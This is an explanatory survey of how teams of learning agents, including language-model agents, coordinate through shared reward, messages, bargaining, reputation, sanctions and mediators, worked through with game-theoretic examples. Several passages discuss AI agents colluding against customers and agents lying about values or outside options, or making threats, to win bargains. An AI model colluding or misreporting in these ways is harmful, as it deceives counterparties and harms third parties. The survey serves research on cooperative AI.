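# Communication, negotiation, trust and sanctions in teams of learning agents

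## Shared reward and what is added to it

A learning agent is a program that gets its behaviour from training on feedback. Some are reinforcement learners, which begin with little skill and improve by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Others run on language models such as GPT or Claude, which have already learned from large amounts of text. When several agents act in the same place, the result of each one's choices depends on what the others do, so designers need a way to make them cooperate. The simplest is a shared reward, in which every agent receives the same score for the joint result. A shared reward leaves several problems unsolved, and it usually cannot be used for agents that serve different owners. Researchers have therefore borrowed methods from human groups, letting agents send messages, make agreements, keep track of who is reliable, and punish one another.

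Suppose two robots carry parcels across a warehouse to a loading dock. Each robot sees a few metres around it and repeatedly chooses whether to drive, turn, lift or wait. The rule it uses to choose is its policy. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) defines a policy as a function from the state of the world to probabilities over actions; an agent that sees only part of the world uses its history of observations instead. As the robot acts, it receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts the policy to increase their sum over time. If both robots receive one point whenever a parcel reaches the dock, whichever of them carried it, they have a shared reward. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) writes this as R₁ = R₂ = … = R_N = R, where N agents have the same reward function R.

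### What one score settles and what it leaves open

A shared reward removes conflict of interest. Two robots rewarded only for their own deliveries could gain by grabbing the nearest parcels or blocking an aisle. With a shared reward, neither robot gains from these moves unless they help the pair. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) state this formally in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*. If n agents pool their rewards and split them equally, each agent's payoff is the total divided by n, so even a purely self-interested agent maximises the group's total by maximising its own payoff.

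Agents that share a reward may still not know what their teammates know. Suppose one robot sees spilled oil in the east aisle while another, out of sight, is about to turn into that aisle. Both would be better off if the second robot knew about the oil. Their shared score will drop after the skid, but the drop carries no information about oil. Sunehag and colleagues point out that sharing a reward in this situation also confuses learning, because an agent keeps receiving rewards and losses caused by its teammates' actions out of view.

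Even without private information, a team may have several equally good plans. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and both get a point if they pull the same one. Their interests are identical and nothing is hidden, but they can do no better than choose at random and match one time in ten. If one lever is worth 0.9 points instead of 1, both should pull it because it is the only one that stands out. Choosing at random among the other nine would earn them only about 0.11 points on average. Agents that Hu and colleagues trained in the usual way, by playing with their own training partners, settled on a 1-point lever instead. They scored perfectly in training but failed when paired with agents from a separate training run.

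Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, tested whether the human conventions that language models bring with them help them coordinate. In their game, Cat & Dog, Alice sees which animal is present and Bob has to guess it. Alice can switch a light on or off with no effect on the reward, or give up 5 to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal too. The pair gains 10 if Bob guesses correctly and loses 10 if he guesses wrong. If both read the light the same way, they get the full 10, but there are two ways to read it and they can't agree on one beforehand, so the sensible choice is to remove the wall and take a sure 5. Gemini 3 Pro kept using "light on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that it naturally meant dog. Results from newer models were mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 5 removed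 it more often when it reasoned for longer. When both agents' prompts included a short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, they took the safe 5.

Conventions can also do harm when each agent has thoroughly learned a different one. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained one GPT-3.5 model to pull over to the right for ambulances, as in the United States, and another to pull over to the left, as in India. Together they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

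The remaining problem is credit assignment, or working out whose action earned the reward. If two robots deliver forty parcels to the dock, the one that carried thirty-five gets the same reward as the one that carried five. Sunehag and colleagues describe one possible result, which they call the "lazy agent" problem. When two football players learn only from their team's goals and one becomes the better scorer, the other's shots lower the team's average result, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting. The researchers' remedy is to have the learning system estimate the team's future reward as a sum of parts, one per agent, each depending only on what that agent sees and does. In their maze tasks, this beat both separate learners and a single central one, but it requires someone who can train all the agents together.

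### Different owners and mixed motives

Often no one person is in charge of all the agents. The two robots might belong to rival delivery firms that rent the same warehouse. *MPAC* (2026), a proposal for a coordination protocol, uses the word "principal" for whoever an agent answers to. It notes that when there are several principals, nobody has the authority to settle a dispute by decree, the agents may have different goals, and some may have reason to misreport what they know. A shared reward would require each firm to build a robot that gives as much weight to the rival's parcels as to its own. Hammond and colleagues doubt that changing the agents' objectives will help when self-interested developers build the agents independently.

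Interests can conflict within a team as well as between rival firms. Du and colleagues observe that giving football players a bonus for each goal they score is enough to turn their team into a mixed-motive setting, where interests partly agree and partly conflict. A player who used to pass whenever that was best for the team may now prefer to shoot.

The standard small model of such a setting is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and receive these payoffs (row player first):

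| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns one point more than cooperating whatever the other player does, so defection *dominates* cooperation. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Yet both players would prefer the 2 points each gets from mutual cooperation to the 1 point each gets from mutual defection. A situation like this, where each player gains by not cooperating but all do worse if nobody cooperates, is called a social dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) put six current language models into a single round of this game, with the same payoffs, and into three other social dilemmas, and the models defected throughout.

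For larger groups the usual model is the public goods game. Each of n agents starts with an endowment e and contributes some amount c to a common pool. The pool grows by a factor r and everyone gets an equal share of it, so agent i ends up with

$$\pi_i = e_i - c_i + \frac{r}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j .$$

In *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), the dilemma arises when r lies between 1 and the number of agents, n. Each contributed token is then worth r to the group, which is more than the one token given up, but only r/n to the agent that gave it, which is less. With four agents, 20 tokens each and r = 1.6, every agent ends with 32 tokens if all contribute everything and 20 if nobody contributes. If three contribute everything and the fourth contributes nothing, the fourth ends with 44 and the others with 24 each.

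The two games are closely related. If two players have three tokens each and must contribute all or nothing at r = 4/3, subtracting 2 from every payoff gives exactly the table above.

Willis and colleagues examine how much reward agents must share to deter defection. Each agent keeps a fraction s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. For the payoffs used here, s can rise to two thirds before defection becomes worthwhile again. In the public goods game the limit is r/n, which is 0.4 in the example with four agents and shrinks as the group grows if r stays fixed. Rival owners could therefore, in principle, rebuild part of a shared reward by trading shares of their income, but they would have to bind themselves to pay.

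### Messages, agreements, trust and sanctions

The effort to give learning agents such means took shape as a research programme with *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020). The paper argued that machine learning had focused too much on chess, Go, two-player poker and other games of pure conflict, which are rare. In the vast majority of the 144 distinct games where two players each have two options and rank the outcomes, the players have some common interest. The paper named four capabilities for research: *understanding* (predicting what actions lead to and what others will do), *communication*, *commitment* (making promises and threats that others can believe) and *institutions* (the norms, rules and reputation systems around the agents). The four additions below cover much the same ground but are sorted by what an agent can do.

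Agents can use messages to share private information and to choose between competing plans. The robot reports the oil; one stranger says "lever four" and the pair's expected score rises from 0.1 to 1. These messages are cheap talk, meaning that they have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody. Cheap talk is enough when agents have identical preferences because, as Hammond and colleagues note, the agent who announces a plan has no reason to lie and the one who hears it has no reason to deviate. At the other extreme is the prisoner's dilemma, where the players already know everything relevant and, as Dafoe and colleagues stress, defection remains the better choice whatever the other player says. Between these extremes, how much a message can convey depends on how far the agents' interests overlap.

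Agreements are meant to remove the temptation to defect, which remains when players can only talk. An agreement is binding if its parties cannot break it or an outsider enforces it. Suppose one player can bind itself to cooperate if, and only if, the other does. The other player then gets 2 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Two forms of agreement are common in the literature. A contract restricts the parties' actions or sets payments between them that depend on what they do. A mediator is a third party to which agents may delegate their decisions, and it follows a rule they know in advance.

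Most agreements between programs are not binding, and a partner whose interests partly conflict with an agent's may lie. Trust is an agent's willingness to rely on a message or promise when it could lose by doing so. An agent needs a way to judge which partners to trust, because it can be exploited if it trusts all of them and misses useful information if it trusts none. Its own experience helps only with partners it has met before. Reputation, which is information about past conduct that reaches agents who did not witness it, is meant to help with the others.

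A sanction is a penalty or reward that one agent imposes on another because of what the other did. Sanctions change the payoffs directly and are meant for cases where no outside authority will enforce anything. Sanctioning usually lowers the payoff of the agent that does it, which allows second-order free riding, where an agent enjoys the cooperation that sanctions produce but leaves the sanctioning to others. The credit problem also applies, because an agent needs to know who caused an outcome before it sanctions anyone. For example, a robot that fines its partner for a lost parcel needs to know that the partner lost it.

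Sanctions require players to have individual stakes, whereas messages do not, as the levers show. If a defector in the prisoner's dilemma is fined 2 points, which go to a partner who cooperated, the outcome (3, 0) becomes (1, 2). Players who care about their own score then do better by cooperating, whichever move the other makes. But if the players value only the sum, the fine cannot change what they do, because the sum is 3 with or without it. A fine that destroyed points would lower the sum, so these players would have a reason never to impose it. A designer can score teammates separately during training to get a lazy one to contribute, but then the reward is no longer shared.

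### How cooperation fails, and how anyone would know

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into three kinds. In *miscoordination*, agents fail to cooperate although they have the same goal, like the two drivers and the ambulance. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate, as in a depleted fishery or a war. *Collusion* is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants, as when pricing programs keep prices high at the customers' expense. The possibility of collusion means the whole programme can do harm as well as good, since a message channel or an enforceable promise helps a cartel as well as a team. Dafoe and colleagues had already listed collusion among the possible harms. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems become more capable, while conflict and collusion may get worse. The Cat & Dog results give some reason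 to doubt that miscoordination will fade, at least where agents cannot talk beforehand.

Game theorists can prove that a cooperative equilibrium exists for rational players, but such a proof doesn't show whether actual agents will find it. Tewolde and colleagues prove that repeated play, reputation, mediators and contracts can each support, in equilibrium, any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the original game. When they tried the same devices on language models, some worked far better than others.

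Experiments with reinforcement learners help answer that question, because the experimenter sets the rewards and can repeat the training with one feature removed. This gives good evidence of cause within the experiment's small environment. Comparing different experiments is harder because, as Tewolde and colleagues point out, designers build such agents for one particular mechanism, so it is unclear what "the same" agent would be under another.

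A language model can read the rules of any game and play it, which solves the comparison problem but introduces others. When Hayler and colleagues renamed "light on" and "light off" as red and blue lights, GPT models removed the wall more often, though the payoffs were unchanged. They consider success in such simple games "necessary but not sufficient" for coordination in the real world. Findings about people also may not carry over to language models. In human groups, adding a punishment stage to the public goods game raised final contributions by about twelve tokens. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a slight fall among language-model agents at every model size tested.

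The remaining method is to observe systems in actual use, with real owners, money and customers. Few such observations exist. Of the thirteen case studies in Hammond and colleagues, three are historical and the other ten are experiments or published research results. Observers also can't rerun events under different conditions. For example, one of the three historical cases is the flash crash of 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices, and nobody can repeat it without the trading algorithms to see what difference they made.

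## Theory of talk and bargaining

Game theorists have studied what talk can achieve between perfectly rational players, from teammates who share one reward to a buyer and a seller who each gain by hiding what they would pay or accept.

### A team with one reward

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) defines a standard model of a team, the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (DEC-POMDP). At each step, every agent receives its own observation of the world and picks an action. The actions together determine the team's reward and the probabilities of what happens next. A planner who knows the whole model looks for the policies, one per agent, that give the highest expected total reward over a fixed number of steps.

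Planning for a team is much harder than planning for one agent. A computer can solve problems in the class P in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Problems in PSPACE need a polynomial amount of memory but may take much more time, and for problems in NEXP even checking a proposed solution may take exponential time. A problem is "complete" for a class if it is among the hardest in that class. Planning for a single agent is P-complete if the agent sees the full state of the world and PSPACE-complete if it sees only part. Bernstein and colleagues prove that planning for two or more agents with partial views is NEXP-complete, so no polynomial-time method can exist, and the worst cases probably take doubly exponential time.

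Their proof uses a puzzle. Two agents each learn the position of one square in a large grid and must lay a tile on it without knowing the other's square. The team loses a point if the tiles break a rule, for example if the agents have the same square and lay different tiles, or have neighbouring squares and lay tiles that don't match. To be sure of never losing the point, the agents need a valid tiling of the entire grid in advance. In a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, forty steps are enough to reveal both agents' squares one binary digit at a time, so a short task can require a plan for more than a million squares. If the agents could tell each other their squares, they would only need to find two tiles that fit.

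Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, prove that free communication has this effect in general. In their model the agents observe, then send messages, then act, and a message can lower the team's reward but cannot raise it directly. When messages carry no penalty, no agent can do better than to report everything it observes. An agent that has heard every observation can work out what it would have known under any other scheme, including silence or lying, and act accordingly, so full reporting gives the team at least as much reward. The team is then equivalent to a single decision-maker that receives every observation and chooses every action.

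The table gives the class for which the planning problem is complete in each case.

| What the agents observe | No messages | Messages at any cost | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the full state | P | P | P |
| Their observations together reveal the state | NEXP | NEXP | P |
| Part of the state may stay hidden from all of them | NEXP | NEXP | PSPACE |
| Nobody observes anything | NP | NP | NP |

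Messages make no difference in the first and last rows because the agents have nothing to tell each other. The middle column includes message penalties so high that no agent would ever communicate, so its worst case is as hard as having no communication. A small penalty doesn't necessarily make planning intractable. Pynadath and Tambe note that the simplification holds wherever reporting everything is still the best policy.

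Messages between machines usually cost time. Bernstein and colleagues mention two robots pushing a box, which may lose time for pushing whenever they talk. Each robot then has to act on its own sensors between messages and judge when a message is worth the delay. STEAM, a teamwork program that Pynadath and Tambe analyse, has a simple rule for announcing that a job is finished: send the message if

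$$\tau \cdot C_{mt} > C_c ,$$

where τ is the probability that some teammates haven't noticed, C_mt is the cost of their carrying on regardless, and C_c is the cost of the message. If there is a 30% chance that the other robot will make a wasted trip costing 10, a message is worth sending at any cost below 3. Pynadath and Tambe also derive the exact condition for sending this one message. It compares the team's expected reward with and without the message across all possible histories, so the time needed to compute it can grow exponentially with the length of the task. By that standard, STEAM talks too much in a significant range of settings.

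### Reports from a biased source

A listener whose interests differ from the speaker's has to consider why the speaker wants it to believe something. Suppose one firm's robot knows how urgent its parcel is, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a rival firm's robot controls the only lift. The lift robot wants to give each parcel priority that matches its urgency, but the parcel robot wants slightly more than that. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this kind of situation, in which a sender who knows something the receiver doesn't sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both.

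In a standard example, which Columbia University uses in its lecture slides, the unknown quantity t is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and losses grow with the square of the error. If the receiver chooses y and the sender's bias is b, their payoffs are

$$U_{\text{receiver}} = -(y-t)^2, \qquad U_{\text{sender}} = -(y-t-b)^2 .$$

Exact reports can't be part of an equilibrium here. If the receiver takes them at face value, the sender adds b to the truth. If the receiver subtracts some amount c to correct for this, the sender adds b + c, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) point out in *Cheap Talk*.

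Vague reports can survive. Suppose the sender divides the scale into intervals and reports only which one t lies in, and the receiver chooses the midpoint of that interval. A sender whose t falls exactly on the border between two intervals must be indifferent between the two midpoints, or senders near the border would misreport. Its preferred outcome, t + b, therefore has to lie halfway between them. For neighbouring borders a₀, a₁ and a₂ this means

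$$a_1 + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_0+a_1}{2} + \frac{a_1+a_2}{2}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad a_2 - a_1 = (a_1 - a_0) + 4b .$$

Each interval is 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest has width w, N intervals fill the scale when Nw + 2N(N−1)b = 1. Since w must be positive, the number of distinguishable messages is at most the largest whole number N for which 2N(N−1)b < 1.

With a bias of 0.05, the expression is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the parcel robot can send three distinguishable messages. The intervals run from 0 to 0.13, from 0.13 to 0.47 and from 0.47 to 1, and the lift robot responds with priorities of about 0.07, 0.30 and 0.73. A robot whose parcel has urgency 0.40 would prefer a priority of 0.45. It can get 0.30 by telling the truth or 0.73 by exaggerating, and 0.30 is closer, so it tells the truth. With a bias of 0.25, the expression is exactly 1 for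 two intervals, and it must be below 1, so no message is informative and the lift robot gives every parcel a priority of 0.5.

Crawford and Sobel prove that equilibria in their model always have this form. They also show, under further assumptions, that both sides prefer the finest possible division before the sender learns t, and that the receiver does better as the two sides' preferences become more alike. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the original proof that such equilibria exist and gave a correct one.

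Less informative equilibria exist too. If the receiver ignores all messages, the sender may as well send noise, and if the sender sends noise, the receiver is right to ignore it. Farrell and Rabin call this "babbling" and note that it is always an equilibrium, even between players with identical interests. They consider babbling absurd for people who share a language. People start from the usual meaning of words and then ask whether the speaker has a reason to lie, so they may disbelieve a claim but will understand it.

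### Promises about what one will do

Agents also talk about their own plans, which they can still change after speaking. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for such messages. A message is *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is *self-committing* if the speaker, once believed, has an incentive to do what it said. "I'll pull lever four" passes both tests when two strangers only need to pull the same lever.

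In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate isn't credible. A player gains when its partner cooperates, so it wants the partner to believe the promise whether or not it intends to keep it. It also has no reason to keep the promise, since defecting is better for it whatever the partner does. Talk can't help, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

The stag hunt does have one. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose between stag and rabbits. They can only catch a stag together, and a lone rabbit hunter has no competition. Farrell and Rabin use these payoffs (Artemis first):

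| | Calliope: stag | Calliope: rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis: stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis: rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Both hunting stag and both hunting rabbits are equilibria. The stag equilibrium is better for both hunters but riskier. A hunter should hunt stag only if the chance that the other will too is at least seven in eight. Without talk, a little doubt is enough to make both hunt rabbits. A credible promise to hunt stag could remove that doubt, and it would be self-committing, because a hunter who expects the other to hunt stag wants to do the same.

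Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, objected that such a promise carries no information. Even if Artemis secretly plans to hunt rabbits, she prefers Calliope to go for stag, since she then gets 8 instead of 7. She would therefore make the promise whatever she planned. Farrell and Rabin accept that this argument has force but suspect that talk will still help considerably in getting the hunters to choose stag. Aumann and they disagree about how players choose between two equilibria, which the equilibrium conditions alone don't determine.

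Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested Aumann's objection on people. Talk led to coordination when senders spoke before choosing their action, but reversing the order changed behaviour. This makes sense if a promise works partly by changing the speaker's own plans. If the speaker has already chosen rabbits, promising stag can't change that choice, and the speaker has only the motive that Aumann described.

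Farrell and Rabin see the same structure in an invitation to collude. A firm that proposes joint output cuts to a rival would like the rival to agree even if the firm does not intend to cut its own output. By Aumann's reasoning, such invitations should be harmless, but Farrell and Rabin point out that antitrust law is against them and that experimental evidence generally supports the law.

### Dividing what an agreement brings

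If several agreements are possible and the players rank them differently, each will argue for its favourite. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule for what two rational players should agree on. Let u₁ and u₂ be what the players get from an agreement, and d₁ and d₂ what they get without one. The Nash bargaining solution is the available agreement that maximises

$$(u_1-d_1)(u_2-d_2).$$

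Nash derived this rule from a few conditions. The players never accept an agreement if another would be better for both. If their positions are symmetrical, they gain equally. If agreements they wouldn't have chosen become unavailable, their choice stays the same. Their choice also doesn't depend on the units in which each player measures its utility. To prove that only the product rule meets these conditions, Nash sets both disagreement payoffs at zero and rescales the utilities so that the agreement with the largest product is at (1, 1). All available agreements then fit inside a symmetrical square with one side on the line u₁ + u₂ = 2. If the whole square were available, symmetry and efficiency would require (1, 1). Removing the unavailable parts doesn't change that choice.

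Suppose two agents can divide 10 units if they agree, but the first gets 2 and the second gets 4 if they don't. If the first agent's share is x, Nash's rule chooses the x that maximises (x − 2)(6 − x), which is 4. The agents get 4 and 6, and each gains 2 over its outside option. The gains are equal here because the agents can transfer units one for one. In Nash's barter example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, each measured on his own scale, and the two scales can't be compared. Designers of agents for the board game Diplomacy have used Nash's rule to choose between possible deals.

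When two agents divide 10 units and their outside options, d₁ and d₂, add up to less than 10, the first agent's share is (10 + d₁ − d₂)/2. Suppose the true outside options are 2 and 4, which gives the first agent 4 units. If it claims an outside option of 4 and the second agent believes it, it gets 5 instead. Each unit of exaggeration adds half a unit to an agent's share, so the second agent is also tempted to exaggerate. If the first claims 5 and the second claims 6, the claims add up to more than 10 and there seems to be nothing to share. The agents then walk away with 2 and 4, losing the 4 units they could have divided.

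Agents can also lie about their preferences. Suppose both outside options are zero and the first agent values x units at √x, so each further unit matters less to it. Nash's rule then gives it 3.3 of the 10 units. If it pretends to value every unit equally, it gets 5. Nash avoided the problem by assuming that each player fully knows the other's preferences. *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (Sobel, 1981) drops that assumption and analyses bargaining as a game in which the players choose which utility functions to report.

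### Threats

An agent may also be able to change the outside options. A common starting point, given in lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London, is to set d₁ and d₂ at the payoff each player can guarantee itself whatever the other does. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 1 for each player, and Nash's rule then selects mutual cooperation if the players can bind themselves to it. But a player can threaten to harm the other if the talks fail, instead of protecting its own payoff.

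Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended the theory to cover threats. In the division of 10 units, suppose the first agent can threaten an action that would cut its own outside option from 2 to 1 and the other's from 4 to 2. The threat raises the first agent's share from 4 to 4.5. A threat helps the agent making it if it would hurt the other agent more, even though carrying it out would hurt both. But once talks have failed, the first agent would rather take 2 than 1, so the second has no reason to believe the threat unless something forces the first to carry it out. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, find that enforcement is much less of a problem when the players meet repeatedly and can write contracts.

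### Trade when values are private

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, prove that no bargaining procedure can completely solve the problem of lying. A seller owns an object that a buyer may want. Each knows only its own value for the object, and the possible ranges of the two values overlap. An ideal procedure would transfer the object exactly when the buyer values it more, leave neither side expecting a loss from taking part, and need no outside money. No procedure does all three if the traders act in their own interest.

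The proof covers every possible negotiation. For any equilibrium of a bargaining game, one can build a machine that takes both traders' reported values and plays their equilibrium strategies for them. Neither trader gains by lying to the machine, because a lie would only make it play a different strategy, and switching strategies would not have helped the trader in the original game. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only need to examine procedures in which honest reporting is an equilibrium.

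One way to remove the incentive to lie is to have the buyer pay the seller's reported value and the seller receive the buyer's reported value. Neither can then improve its price by lying, but each receives the entire gain from trade, so an outsider must pay a subsidy equal to that gain. If both values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the subsidy averages 1/6, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no efficient procedure can work with a smaller one.

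Without a subsidy, the best procedure produces a trade only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A simple game achieves this, in which both name a price at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with value 0.3 asks for 0.45, a buyer with value 0.5 offers about 0.42, and they miss a trade worth 0.2. About 44% of worthwhile trades fail this way, but they are the less valuable ones, so the traders still realise 84% of the possible gains.

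The limit depends on its assumptions. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 always gives efficient trade. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) drops the assumption that money is worth the same to a trader with or without the object. It finds that efficient trade is then possible if the traders' utilities are not too responsive to their private information.

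### Learners in place of rational players

These proofs assume that the players understand the situation from the start. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver knows the size of the sender's bias. Nash assumes equal bargaining skill. Pynadath and Tambe assume that all agents know the same model of the world, that messages arrive instantly and without error, and that no agent forgets anything. A reinforcement learner has to discover the payoffs by trial and error while its partner is changing too.

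Language is an even bigger gap between the theory and learning agents. Farrell and Rabin could dismiss babbling because people already share words, but agents trained from scratch don't. At first the sender's signals are random, so the receiver loses nothing by ignoring them, and the sender then has no reason to make them informative. Babbling and a perfect code are both equilibria, and the theory can't predict which one training will reach. Language models do start with a shared language, but the players in Cat & Dog couldn't tell from it which animal a light stood for.

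Rational players also lie whenever they would gain by it, but real players may not. Farrell and Rabin cite an experiment in which people who could talk while bargaining gained more from trade than Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit allows, and they suggest that some people tell the truth even when lying would benefit them. They add that people often play the prisoner's dilemma as if they wanted to cooperate with anyone who cooperates with them. A language model may have learned such habits from human text, and further training for profit may weaken them. The theory shows how much an agent could gain by lying, but it can't predict whether a particular model will lie.

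Some results need much weaker assumptions. If a learner's reward in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma is its own score, defecting earns it more whatever messages it sends or receives, so training pushes it towards defection. No training method can make a team perform better than the best plan for the same sensors and actions under free and complete communication. The NEXP-completeness result is less informative about learners, because it concerns the worst case for finding the best plan, and a team may quickly learn a plan that is good but not optimal.

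## Theory of enforcement by repetition, reputation, punishment, mediators and contracts

Enforcement lowers the payoff from defecting, which talk alone cannot do. The examples use the earlier prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gets 2 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 3 and the partner gets 0.

### Repeated play

Two delivery robots from rival firms keep meeting in the same narrow aisle, and after each meeting they will meet again with probability δ. Both follow the *grim trigger* strategy, cooperating until either one defects and then defecting in every later round. This is an extreme form of direct reciprocity, where an agent treats a partner according to how that partner has treated it.

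If both robots stick to grim trigger, each expects 2 points now and 2 in every later round, which adds up to 2/(1−δ). A robot that defects gets 3 points now but only 1 in every later round. Cooperating is at least as good if

$$\frac{2}{1-\delta} \;\ge\; 3 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \delta \ge \frac{1}{2}.$$

Defecting gains a robot one point in the current round and loses it one point in each later round. When δ is one half, the expected number of later rounds is one, so the gain equals the expected loss. This calculation is the same in every round, so a robot gains nothing by waiting before it defects. At δ = 0.8, which Tewolde and colleagues use in their main experiments, cooperating throughout is worth 10 points and defecting at once is worth 7.

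The threat behind grim trigger is credible. After a defection, each robot expects the other to defect forever, so its best reply is to defect too, which earns 1 point instead of 0. Nash's bargainers, by contrast, could make threats they would rather not carry out.

Cooperation depends on the robots not knowing which meeting is the last. If they know it is the tenth, they will defect then, because no later meeting remains in which defection could be punished. Since they will defect in the tenth meeting whatever happens in the ninth, they will defect in the ninth too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier meeting, back to the first.

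Mistakes are a bigger practical problem. If each robot defects by accident 1% of the time, the pair will more likely than not have lost cooperation permanently within 35 rounds. Tit-for-tat, which did well in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, copies the partner's last move. After one accident, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting and average 1.5 points each until another accident changes the pattern. Cooperation recovers by itself if the robots respond to any defection by defecting for two rounds and then cooperating again. At δ = 0.8, a robot that defects under this rule gains 1 point and expects to lose 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44, so the rule deters it. With a single round of punishment it would lose only 0.8, which is too little to deter it. At δ = 0.5, where players are only just patient enough to cooperate, no temporary punishment is long enough to deter defection.

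### Records of strangers

If the robots rarely meet the same partner twice, the victim of a defection gets no chance to respond, but another robot can respond if it knows what happened. In this arrangement, called indirect reciprocity, agents treat a partner according to how it has treated others. A defector still gains one point now and loses one in each later round, no matter who defects on it. The threshold for δ is therefore again one half, where δ is now the chance of playing another round with anyone. Dafoe and colleagues compare reputation to collateral because it gives an agent something valuable to lose even in a brief encounter.

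The record has to reach enough of the future partners. Suppose each new partner sees it with probability q and cooperates if it sees nothing. A robot that always defects then gets 1 point from informed partners and 3 from the rest, or 3 − 2q on average after the first round. Compared with a steady 2 points from cooperating, this doesn't pay if

$$(2q-1)\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta} \ge 1 .$$

At δ = 0.8, at least five in eight partners must see the record for cooperation to last. If fewer than half see it, always defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating, however long the game is likely to last.

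An agent that can discard its identity reduces q to zero, because it can defect, register under a new name and meet the next partner with a clean record. A registration fee of at least 1/δ, or 1.25 points in this example, removes the gain, but honest newcomers have to pay it too. Treating every newcomer with suspicion also burdens honest ones. An agent may also run several false identities that give one another good reports. Dafoe and colleagues list identity verification among the contributions AI research could make to reputation systems, and the calculation above depends on it.

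Even an accurate record can mislead if it lists only who defected. Suppose robot B has defected on a cooperator. Robot A meets B next and defects to punish it. Then robot C meets A and sees a defection on A's record. If C treats all defections alike, A loses C's trust for having punished B. When δ is above one half, A would have done better to let B exploit it, getting 0 instead of 1 once but keeping everyone else's trust. Reputation is supposed to deter defection in this same range of δ, but if every robot reasons this way, none will punish B.

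The *standing* norm, which Tewolde and colleagues use in their proof, avoids this. Every agent starts out "good" and becomes "bad" only by defecting when its partner is good. Two good agents cooperate, and any other pair defects. If B is bad, A can therefore defect on B and remain good. To judge A, C needs to know B's standing at the time, which depends on the standing of B's earlier partners, and so on back to the start. For agents that see only their partners' own past rounds, Tewolde and colleagues prove only that cooperation is a Nash equilibrium, which may rest on threats that agents would not want to carry out.

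With full histories, all the other agents must also judge each dispute between two agents correctly. In the version of standing used in the proof, bad labels are never removed, so one false entry can shut out an honest agent for good.

### Mediators

Players who meet once and have no reputation to protect need some way to commit to cooperating. The commitment has to depend on what the partner does, because if a player commits to cooperate unconditionally, the partner will defect to get 3 points.

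A mediator can supply the condition. Suppose a program offers to choose the robots' moves and publishes its rule: if both robots delegate to it, it cooperates for both, and if only one delegates, it defects for that one. Each robot can still choose its own move instead. The payoffs become (row player first):

| | Delegate | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
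| **Cooperate** | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the partner delegates, delegating earns 2 points, defecting 1 and cooperating 0. If the partner cooperates without delegating, delegating and defecting both earn 3, and cooperating earns 2. If the partner defects, delegating and defecting both earn 1, and cooperating earns 0. Delegating therefore *weakly dominates* the other two options, meaning that it never earns less than either and earns more than both if the partner also delegates.

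The rule also decides how the robots divide the gains, so it matters who writes it. If one firm appoints the mediator and both robots delegate, the mediator might cooperate for both 60% of the time and otherwise defect for that firm's robot while cooperating for the other. That firm's robot then averages 2.4 points and the other averages 1.2. The other robot would get only 1 by refusing, so it has reason to delegate despite the bias.

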